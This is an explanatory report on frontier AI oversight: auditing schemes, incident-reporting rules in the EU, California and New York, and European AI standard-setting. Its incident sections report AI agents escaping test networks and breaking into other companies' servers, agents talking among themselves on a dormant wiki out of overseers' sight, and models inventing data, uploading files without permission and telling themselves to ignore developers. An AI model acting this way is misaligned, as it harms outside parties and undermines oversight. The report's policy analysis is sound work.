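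That check fails if the developer also ran the exercises on a stronger, undisclosed model. At AAL-3 the auditor could look for such a model in the computing records. Training Model M took 69 days on 50,000 chips. If the records showed the same chips equally busy for 100 days, they would have performed about 5.4 × 10^25 operations in the other 31 days, enough to train a second model well above the EU's threshold.

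No company could buy a full AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit when the proposal came out. Brundage and colleagues thought the methods for AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and those for AAL-4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They think governments might need AAL-4 to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

Audit findings also go out of date. If the developer gave Model M a new tool the day after the audit ended, the model might succeed at attacks it had failed at before. The proposal therefore combines periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as who makes decisions, with automatic monitoring of things that change quickly, and would withdraw a finding once its assumptions no longer held. It also warns against auditing only a company's best-behaved product. A good result for the public version of Model M would offer little reassurance if the developer's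 engineers were using a version with no safeguards and broad access to the company's computers.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

Companies can already get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A certification body checks that the company's management system works, including whether the company has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so customers should read the scope before relying on the certificate.

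The certificate covers how a company manages risk and does not show that its models are safe. The certifier of Model M's developer would look for a process for assessing cyberattack risks and for evidence that staff use it. It would not have to run an intrusion exercise, and the standard does not limit how capable or risky a model may be. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. METR's later criticism of the company's evidence doesn't contradict the certificate, because a company can have an orderly process for assessing risk and still reach a conclusion on thin evidence.

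ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements, such as what auditors must know, to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. A national accreditation body can use it to decide whether a certifier is competent. This should make it harder for a firm with no knowledge of AI to sell certificates, but the certificates would still cover only management systems.

The Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts, plans to write criteria meant to let assessors make more specific checks. According to OpenAI, the criteria will be open, modular specifications for models, the infrastructure they run on and the applications that use them.

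Modular criteria could save a lot of duplicate work. If a hospital wanted to buy a diagnosis tool built on Model M, an assessor could check the model once and the toolmaker could reuse the result. A second assessor would then look only at what the toolmaker had added. This works only if the tool runs on the version the first assessor examined and the toolmaker hasn't weakened the model's safeguards. Appia has yet to show that it can turn a broad requirement, such as managing risk properly, into a criterion that two assessors would apply the same way.

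### Who is independent enough

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it. Anthropic itself considers independence a requirement for evaluators, and one of its conditions is that they hold no equity in the firm they evaluate. METR can rely on donors, and reported in an August funding update that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Evaluators can have social as well as financial conflicts of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. The essay also argues that METR has too few staff and that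 Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The evaluators' lack of legal authority seems the most serious problem. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers and the bank can't send them away. Social ties are harder to avoid in a field this small, and METR deserves some credit for disclosing its own. Illinois will give auditors a legal right to documents, which METR lacks, although developers there will still choose and hire their auditor.

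Brundage and colleagues would go further, with standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and audit firms. At AAL-3, someone other than the company would have to fund the audit. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The new body could revoke a careless auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over the body's standards.

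### How much evidence should be public

Deeper access has brought heavier redaction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but have to trust METR about what it contains.

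Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that keeping evidence private is the wrong way to develop a young science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't argue about what it means, and nobody can turn the resulting judgements into a standard.

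This is a good argument about loss of control, where even METR's experts were unsure how to interpret what they saw. It is weaker against an audit of simple facts. For example, a competent auditor can check from private logs whether Model M's developer ran 200 exercises before the release.

Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to protect secrets while still giving auditors access. Auditors could work on monitored computers at the company's offices, or a few team members could see the most sensitive files and report to the rest. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, while the public would get a shorter one. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditing standards already allow. Companies have some reason to be cautious. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys this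 year, although the key was for public models and METR believes no sensitive information was exposed.

### Liability and the shortage of auditors

An outside tester who breaks a model's safeguards may violate the developer's terms of use, and one who publishes too much may be sued for revealing trade secrets. An auditor who wrongly approves a model may face claims from the people it harms. Fear of lawsuits can push auditors towards narrow, heavily qualified statements of little use, but complete immunity would remove a reason to be careful.

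*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes limited legal protection for auditors who follow established best practice. The protection would cover an auditor of Model M who read the logs, took a proper sample and still missed a rare failure, but not one who signed the report without opening the logs. Such a rule depends on agreement about what best practice is, which much of AI auditing still lacks.

Demand for auditors is also about to grow faster than supply. The six companies in the White House agreement need an auditor by the end of December, and the Illinois requirement follows a year later. A full audit of Model M would take people who understand cyberattacks, biology, computer security and how companies make decisions, and few organisations have experts in all four. Anthropic is already dividing the work among METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar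 consortia, with a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, and an accreditation programme with a separate endorsement for each speciality.

Large accounting and consulting firms could fill the gap fastest, since they have the staff and know how to run an audit. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A firm without that expertise could still confirm that Model M's developer has a framework and held the meetings it describes, but it would have much more trouble noticing that the intrusion exercises were too easy.

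## Reporting incidents

An auditor who visits once a year may not learn of a break-in by one of Model M's agents until months later. Incident reporting rules are meant to inform a public authority of such an event within days. The EU, California and New York all have these rules, but they differ on which events must be reported.

### What counts, and when the clock starts

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets a deadline in days for each kind of harm. It adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, such as cyberattacks or the copying of a model's parameters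 out of secure storage by an intruder or by the model itself.

SB 53 covers fewer events. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
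- a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident) turns into actual harm
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it excludes deception during tests designed to bring it out. New York's RAISE Act uses the same term and a similar idea of catastrophic risk, but gives developers much less time to report incidents.

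The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, is a shared form with 29 criteria, and no company has to fill it in. The OECD calls an event an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard if it could plausibly lead to harm. Governments that adopt the form decide who must report and when.

| Rule | Reportable event | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who gets the report |
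|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights law | 15 days | Same | Same |
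| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | New York's AI office |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
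| OECD framework | An AI incident or hazard | None | Nothing | Whoever a government chooses |

SB 53 does not define "discovering", so a developer that spent a week investigating strange log entries could argue that it discovered the incident only at the end of the week. That argument would be harder to make in New York, because a reasonable belief is enough to start the reporting period under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026). The Code likewise covers cases in which a signatory suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. But under all three, the reporting period starts only when somebody notices something, so a developer with poor monitoring could report very late without missing a deadline.

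The EU also expects much more follow-up than the two states do. The developer first reports the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and its own response, and can note what it doesn't know yet. It then updates the report at least every four weeks and sends a final one, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The two states ask for the date, a short plain statement, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and any later amendment is optional.

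### A break-in during a test of Model M

Suppose that on Monday, February 1, 2027, an agent running on Model M escapes its practice network during a test and enters another company's server. Staff notice on Wednesday, February 3, and stop it. Nobody is hurt, and Model M is not yet on sale. Its developer is based in California and has signed the Code's safety chapter.

Under the Code, the developer would have to report a serious cybersecurity breach by Monday, February 8, although it could dispute whether this breach was serious. If the server helped run a power station and the agent did lasting damage there, the deadline would be Friday, February 5.

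The developer could also argue that it owes the EU no report because the AI Act excludes research and testing before release. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers have raised this objection about real incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the Act never defines those conditions in general terms. But the Act describes such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval, which hardly fits an agent that got out by accident.

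The better argument for reporting is that the Code's signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Model M's developer may therefore have promised more than the law requires. The exclusion would be much harder to use if the agent had been running on a version already on sale.

In California, the developer probably wouldn't have to report anything. It lost control of the agent, but nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. It might have to report if the agent had disguised its activity to fool the developer's monitoring. The exception for tests would not help much, because the developer was testing hacking skills, not deception. If the deception also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, a report would be due by Thursday, February 18.

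New York's deadline for reporting the same deception would be Saturday, February 6. Morrison Foerster points out that the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A developer that did all its work on an unreleased model in California might therefore not have to report the deception to New York.

The break-in is thus the kind of event that must be reported in the EU, but it may be exempt because Model M is unreleased. SB 53 applies from the start of training, so the model's unreleased status makes little difference there, but the harm is too small to require a report.

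None of these rules requires the developer to tell the company whose server the agent entered. That company may have its own duty to report a leak of personal data, which it can't fulfil if it doesn't know about the break-in.

The developer would be wise to inform both the company and the AI Office by February 8, whatever its lawyers think of the exclusion. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

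### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had signed the whole Code, including the five-day deadline, when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It handled the break-in through a conventional incident response process and disclosed it publicly the next day, according to SiliconANGLE. The company later conceded in a technical report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

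Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

Commission officials gave a different account, telling reporters on July 31 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission privately before going public, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had disclosed the day before that its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests.

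Both accounts could be true, because a private message to the Commission would not have reached members of Parliament. In that case, Benifei's complaint is about what the Commission passes on. The officials' statement didn't include a date for OpenAI's message, so it doesn't show whether the company met the five-day deadline.

The companies then voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October, Constantin wrote, citing Euronews. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

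In November, the Commission's spokesperson gave more detail about the questions to the two companies, which covered how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission's need to ask how many incidents there were suggests that it didn't trust incident reports to give it a full count.

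In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exclusion. If the Commission takes that view, developers will have a strong reason to report escapes from tests.

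### Misbehaviour that fits no category

While OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, its agents were also using a dormant German-language wiki to communicate with one another, and had written about 18,000 posts there. The public learned of this from outside researchers and Reuters. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that OpenAI had known for weeks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

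OpenAI said it had treated the break-in as a security incident and the wiki posts as a research finding, similar to misaligned behaviour it had described in earlier publications. It said that neither it nor the rest of the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, testing or use, and that it was "past time" to define one.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that OpenAI had signed a reporting standard, the EU Code, but accepts that the wiki posts don't fit cleanly into any of the Code's categories. The posts would also be hard to fit under SB 53, unless the agents were deceiving OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

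OpenAI published the promised framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on September 16, 2026, together with six reports. In one case, a model looked for exposed access keys in public code and then invented earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. In others, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user, or left instructions for themselves to ignore developers' messages. The rules in the table probably wouldn't have required any of the six cases to be reported.

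*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how OpenAI decides which incidents to disclose. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams decide how much investigation it needs. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation take longer. If the reviewers decide against disclosure, employees who disagree can take the case to senior leadership.

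This gives the public more detail than any of the official systems. But OpenAI decides what counts as an incident, and the larger investigations, which generally involve other organisations, have no fixed deadline. If Model M's developer used the same procedure, its investigation of the break-in would probably have no fixed deadline either, because the break-in affected another company.

Some of the six cases were also old by the time OpenAI published them. Fried and Sabin date one upload to October 2025, eleven months before publication. OpenAI says it observed all six in the six months before publication, so presumably nobody noticed that upload for months.

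Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, hopes the framework will inform shared standards and regulations. A shared standard would need a definition of misalignment that different companies would apply in the same way. Without that definition, a developer that looks hard for misbehaviour and publishes everything it finds would seem more dangerous than a competitor that barely looks.

### Near misses and too many reports

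The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories include data on near misses only when those near misses seem connected to a serious incident they are already reporting. If Model M's agent had reached the login page of another company's server and stopped there, the developer would have had nothing to report to the AI Office.

Requiring reports only of serious harm loses a lot of information. If one escape in 200 causes serious harm, an authority told only about serious harm will miss an average of 199 warnings before the first report. Aviation has dealt with this problem by making it safe to report near misses. In the United States, pilots and controllers can send accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes names before sharing them. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for accidental violations that people report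 promptly this way.

AI agents can produce far more near misses than pilots do. Suppose Model M's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and in one task out of 10,000 an agent breaks a minor instruction, for example by saving a file in a forbidden folder. That makes 100 cases a day. If each took an hour to review, this single company's cases would occupy 12 or 13 full-time staff, about a third of the AI Office's 36-person unit.

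Raising the threshold for reports avoids this but can exclude serious incidents. Based on the public facts, even the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify under SB 53 unless the agents' deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Singer and colleagues see both problems. They list how to sort incident information among California's early choices, and they also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

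One compromise would be to require a separate report whenever a model affects outsiders or evades its developer's oversight, even if nobody is hurt. Developers could report other incidents as quarterly totals and give the authority a random sample to read. Model M's break-in would then need its own report, while the misplaced files would only be counted in the total. If that total rose suddenly after an update, the authority might still want to call the developer.

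### Confidentiality and protection for employees

Developers are more likely to be frank if their competitors and their opponents in court can't read the reports. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. The *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. Officials in both states may pass reports on to other authorities. Reports under the EU Code also go to authorities, not to the public.

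The public will instead get anonymised, aggregated annual summaries from the two states. California's first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's a year later. Anonymity will be hard to preserve because frontier developers are few and journalists already know about some of the incidents. If officials remove enough detail to hide the company, they may also remove what other developers need to avoid the same mistake. They could publish the technical cause separately, some months later, and leave out the date and the victim.

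If a developer decides not to report an incident, confidentiality doesn't help, and the authorities may depend on an employee to tell them. SB 53's protection against retaliation covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for warning the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

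Suppose an engineer in another department notices that Model M's agent has entered the server, and managers tell her to forget it. SB 53's special whistleblower protections would not cover her. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she had reasonable cause to believe that the developer had broken a law, but here the developer may not have broken any. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions like California's.

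The EU's Code says that one sign of a healthy attitude to risk is not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds for believing it. The EU's general whistleblower directive also protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, and another for complaints from the public. The engineer could therefore report to the AI Office, although it might conclude that the test fell outside the Act.

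### One channel or several

A serious break-in could require Model M's developer to report to the AI Office, one or more national authorities and two American states within two weeks, while its staff are still investigating. A single reporting channel would save them work and let one group of analysts notice that agents at three companies had escaped in the same way.

California and New York can each designate a federal reporting rule, which leaves room for a partial merger. The New York office would still receive a copy of every report. That seems sensible, because a state that relied entirely on a federal agency might not hear about incidents if the agency lost interest.

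But one channel can't serve every purpose. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry association, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing and incident response. If Model M's agent is still inside the server, the server's owner needs a phone call within minutes. Other developers need to know about the weakness that let the agent out, preferably before their own agents find it. A regulator needs a fuller account that it can compare with later reports.

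The easiest step for regulators would be to agree on a common form that developers could send to several of them. The Code's initial report already includes the date and the description that California and New York ask for, so the developer would only have to add why the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The OECD's criteria could serve the same purpose for more countries. Agreeing on who may read the completed form would be much harder. Virkkunen has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in are often international, but a developer may be less frank with the AI Office if it expects a dozen other governments to see the report.

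## How a draft becomes a standard, and who writes it

A common form for incident reports might fit on a few pages, but it could take years to become a formal standard. National standards bodies vote on drafts at ISO and IEC, and at their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. Model M's developer has no vote, but it can send engineers to the working groups that write the drafts.

### From proposal to published text

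Suppose that in January 2027 a national body proposes an international standard on how testers should report the uncertainty of a model's score. The proposal would go to SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI. The committee's participating members have agreed to vote and contribute to the work, and its other members are observers.

| Step | ISO and IEC | CEN and CENELEC |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree, and usually at least five must promise experts | A committee or board accepts the project; for a harmonised standard, the Commission must have requested it |
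| Drafting | A working group writes the text, and the committee comments on it, sometimes in several rounds | Much the same |
| Enquiry | National bodies vote and send comments for 12 weeks | Same |
| Final vote | National bodies vote yes or no within 8 weeks | Same |
| Publication | Each country chooses whether to adopt the standard | Every member must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw conflicting ones |

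Working groups look for consensus, which means no important group still opposes the text on a substantial point, even if not everyone likes it. The public usually first sees the draft during the enquiry and can comment through a national body.

An international draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 21 participating members vote for the draft on uncertainty and 9 vote against, it meets the two-thirds requirement with 70 percent but fails because 30 percent of all votes are against it. If six observers also vote in favour, the share against falls to 25 percent and the draft passes. The committee can skip the final vote if the enquiry leads to no technical changes.

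European votes also depend on population. A draft passes only if at least 55 percent of the members that vote are in favour and their countries have at least 65 percent of the population of all the countries that vote. CEN has members in 34 countries. If Germany, France, Italy and Spain voted against a draft, it would fail even if the other 30 supported it.

ISO committees choose a schedule of 18, 24 or 36 months, so the standard on uncertainty would be due between mid-2028 and early 2030. Voting would take only about five months of that. Most of the rest goes on writing the text and settling disagreements. Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119, the planned standard on testing generative AI, is still at that stage. The European Commission estimates that standards in Europe take about six years on average.

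### The late standards for high-risk AI

The Commission gave CEN and CENELEC much less than six years to write standards for the AI Act. It sent its request on May 22, 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and wanted the standards by April 2025. The two organisations missed that deadline. The Commission amended its request in 2025 to match the final Act, and they also missed the new August deadline.

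By then the European Commission knew that the drafts had problems. About a dozen officials had reviewed all of them in February 2025. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the main issues were how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one should cover.

The committee, JTC 21, had a hard task because legislators were still changing the law it started from, and it had to turn broad aims, such as protecting fundamental rights, into requirements that a company can check. CEN and CENELEC say it has the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation, which is good for legitimacy but probably slows agreement.

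In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two of these measures. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then give final comments. If the enquiry on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a final vote.

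Skipping the vote saves at least eight weeks, but JTC 21 would then deal with the comments from the enquiry only in the standard's next version. Suppose a consumer group points out during the enquiry that a test for bias ignores disabled applicants. If enough national bodies have voted yes, CEN and CENELEC could publish the flawed test anyway, and companies might rely on it until a revision appears.

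The first standard published was EN 18286, on quality management. It covers how a provider organises its work so that its AI systems meet the Act, including how it manages data, handles changes to a system, monitors the system after sale and reports serious incidents. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard, shows a formal approval vote closing on June 11, 2026, so the standard seems to have had its final vote after all. It gives August 4 as the publication date. In October the other requested standards, including prEN 18284, the draft on datasets, were still in preparation.

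EN 18286 is of limited use without the other standards. A provider that follows it has a procedure for identifying risks, but the detailed method is in prEN 18228, which was still a working draft when the enquiry on EN 18286 began.

A published standard creates a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the Official Journal. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had not cited any standard for the AI Act. In June, shortly before EN 18286 was published, its catalogue entry still read "Not Harmonized". The European Parliament's October briefing counted it as a harmonised standard, but under the EU's Standardisation Regulation that term requires only that a European standards organisation adopted the text at the Commission's request. A provider should therefore check the Official Journal for the citation, since the label alone doesn't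 show that the presumption applies.

The Commission's officials assess standards against a checklist that they share with CEN and CENELEC. One criterion is that requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 had a section on competence and another on resources, so the officials may question whether the standard meets this criterion. They will presumably make allowances, since the Act itself requires quality management.

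All of this work is for high-risk systems. As of October 2026, the Commission had still not requested any standards for general-purpose models, so Model M's developer can borrow ideas from these standards but gets no legal benefit from following them.

### The Digital Omnibus

Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to its catalogue, CEN planned to release the first standard for companies two days later. Legislators postponed the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, partly because the standards were missing.

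The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), proposed on November 19, would have started the duties when standards or other guidance became available, or on set dates if they had not by then. The adopted law uses fixed dates. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, reports that standalone high-risk systems now have until December 2027, and high-risk systems that are safety components of regulated products until August 2028. The 2027 date applies to a bank's credit-scoring system, and the 2028 date would apply to a diagnosis tool built on Model M if it counts as a medical device.

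Fixed dates help companies plan, but they don't make a committee work faster. If the standards took the European average of six years from the first request, they would arrive in May 2029, after both dates. CEN and CENELEC aim to finish much sooner. A delay of several months beyond 2026 would still leave the bank some time to prepare, but a longer one would put legislators in the same position as in 2025.

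Raposo thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that, with the Omnibus, "Brussels only bought (itself) more time". That is a fair description of the effect on the standards, because the new dates don't change the committee's task. The extra time still helps the bank, which would otherwise have had to guess what "sufficiently representative" data meant and might have had to rebuild its system later. The postponement doesn't help Model M's developer, whose duties already apply.

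### Who writes the drafts

Writing a standard on high-risk AI involves decisions that are not purely technical. Suppose the bank's system wrongly rejects 5 percent of good applicants from one ethnic group and 8 percent from another. An engineer can measure the gap, but whether it is acceptable is a question of fairness. The European Ombudsman's September 2025 letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, makes the same point about the "broader discretionary choices" that CEN and CENELEC would have to make.

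Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying in Brussels, argues that large technology companies have too much say in those choices. In a January 2025 report it counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55 percent came from companies or consultancies. In July it complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to get the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents published, make consultants name their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

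The Commission answered in February 2026 with a different figure, from a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. Civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the experts in that questionnaire.

Both majorities could be real. A self-employed consultant might count as a consultancy in the first survey and as an independent expert in the second, and some members may not have answered the questionnaire. Outsiders can't easily check, because the results are on a platform that requires a login. The official list of members is also there, but it names the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. The Commission has no official statistics of its own.

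The number of participants is also a poor measure of who has time to write. Model M's developer could pay an engineer $300,000 a year to work on standards with 0.015 percent of its revenue. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives an average EU operating grant of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, including AI. ETUC and three other groups, representing consumers, environmental interests and small businesses, receive about €4.2 million a year in total.

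Those groups still have some influence. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important in the set. ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental group, ECOS, mostly follows the work.

The Commission defended industry's role by pointing out that companies have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. It also rejected the idea of applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude anyone from a company that provides AI systems.

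This is a strong argument against banning conflicts of interest but a weak one against disclosing them, because an engineer from Model M's developer could still help to write a standard if the public knew who employed her. On disclosure, the Commission answered that CEN and CENELEC are private organisations with their own rules, and that somebody would have to assess the effect on their business model. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is supposed to help outsiders follow the work, warns readers that all ongoing projects are confidential.

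The Commission monitors the drafting. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they can explain the Act but can't vote or write the text. When a standard is finished, the Commission can refuse to cite it. Member states and the European Parliament can object after citation, and the Commission may then withdraw or restrict the citation.

These checks largely satisfied the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In her decision of November 25, 2026, summarised in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged it to use the means it has to push the standards bodies to be more open, and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome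 two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The Ombudsman supported Corporate Europe Observatory's main concern, but an Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, so the group gained no right to see the documents. CEN and CENELEC must report to the Commission every six months on the AI standards, including on who takes part, which gives the Commission regular opportunities to act on the suggestions.

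### Free access to standards

Standards bodies earn part of their income by selling standards, which is awkward when a standard has legal effects. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction*, a dispute over building materials, that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. On March 5, 2024, the Court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission had refused, citing copyright, to give copies to two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know.

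The ruling will matter to a small firm that builds a hiring tool on Model M and can't easily buy a whole set of standards. It will also help a rejected job applicant who wants to know which tests the tool should have passed.

The Commission reads the ruling narrowly, arguing that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the public has no such right to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter from April 2026, notes that the Court took no position on minutes and lists of participants. On the Commission's reading, the applicant could demand to see a test for bias once it had legal effect, but would have to rely on the enquiry while the committee was still choosing the test.

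### Ways to get standards sooner

Slow standard-setting is a problem well beyond AI. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, notes that it is on a list of "Terrible Ten" barriers to the EU's single market. On October 6, 2026, the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation, which it expects to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026).

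EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists the main proposed changes to EU standard-setting. The Commission would set clearer deadlines, and companies could use interim documents to support their claims of conformity until the full standard is finished. Other standards organisations could help with urgent or highly specialised work, and the EU could make more use of technical specifications written elsewhere. The proposal would also write the Court's rulings on free access to standards into law, with public repositories, and strengthen the duty to involve small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities.

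Specifications written outside CEN and CENELEC could matter most for frontier AI, since much of the useful work is happening there. The IETF, for example, is drafting a vocabulary for opt-outs, and government institutes have written guidance on benchmarks. If those texts met the proposal's conditions, a European committee could build on them instead of starting again. Interim documents would suit a field that changes every few months, but they are riskier because a company might gain legal protection from a text that few people had examined.

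OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology, welcomed the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026). In their *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (SBS, 2026), published on December 3, Small Business Standards and two other business groups support the aims but ask for stronger representation of small firms. Parliament and the member states still have to examine the proposal, so it will probably come too late for most of the standards JTC 21 is writing now.

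Common specifications would be faster, because the Commission can write them itself. A public authority would also be answerable for the text, which should appeal to critics of industry's influence. But the Commission would lose some of the expertise and agreement that a committee brings. In February it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power for the AI Act, that it preferred to fill gaps with guidance, and that it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

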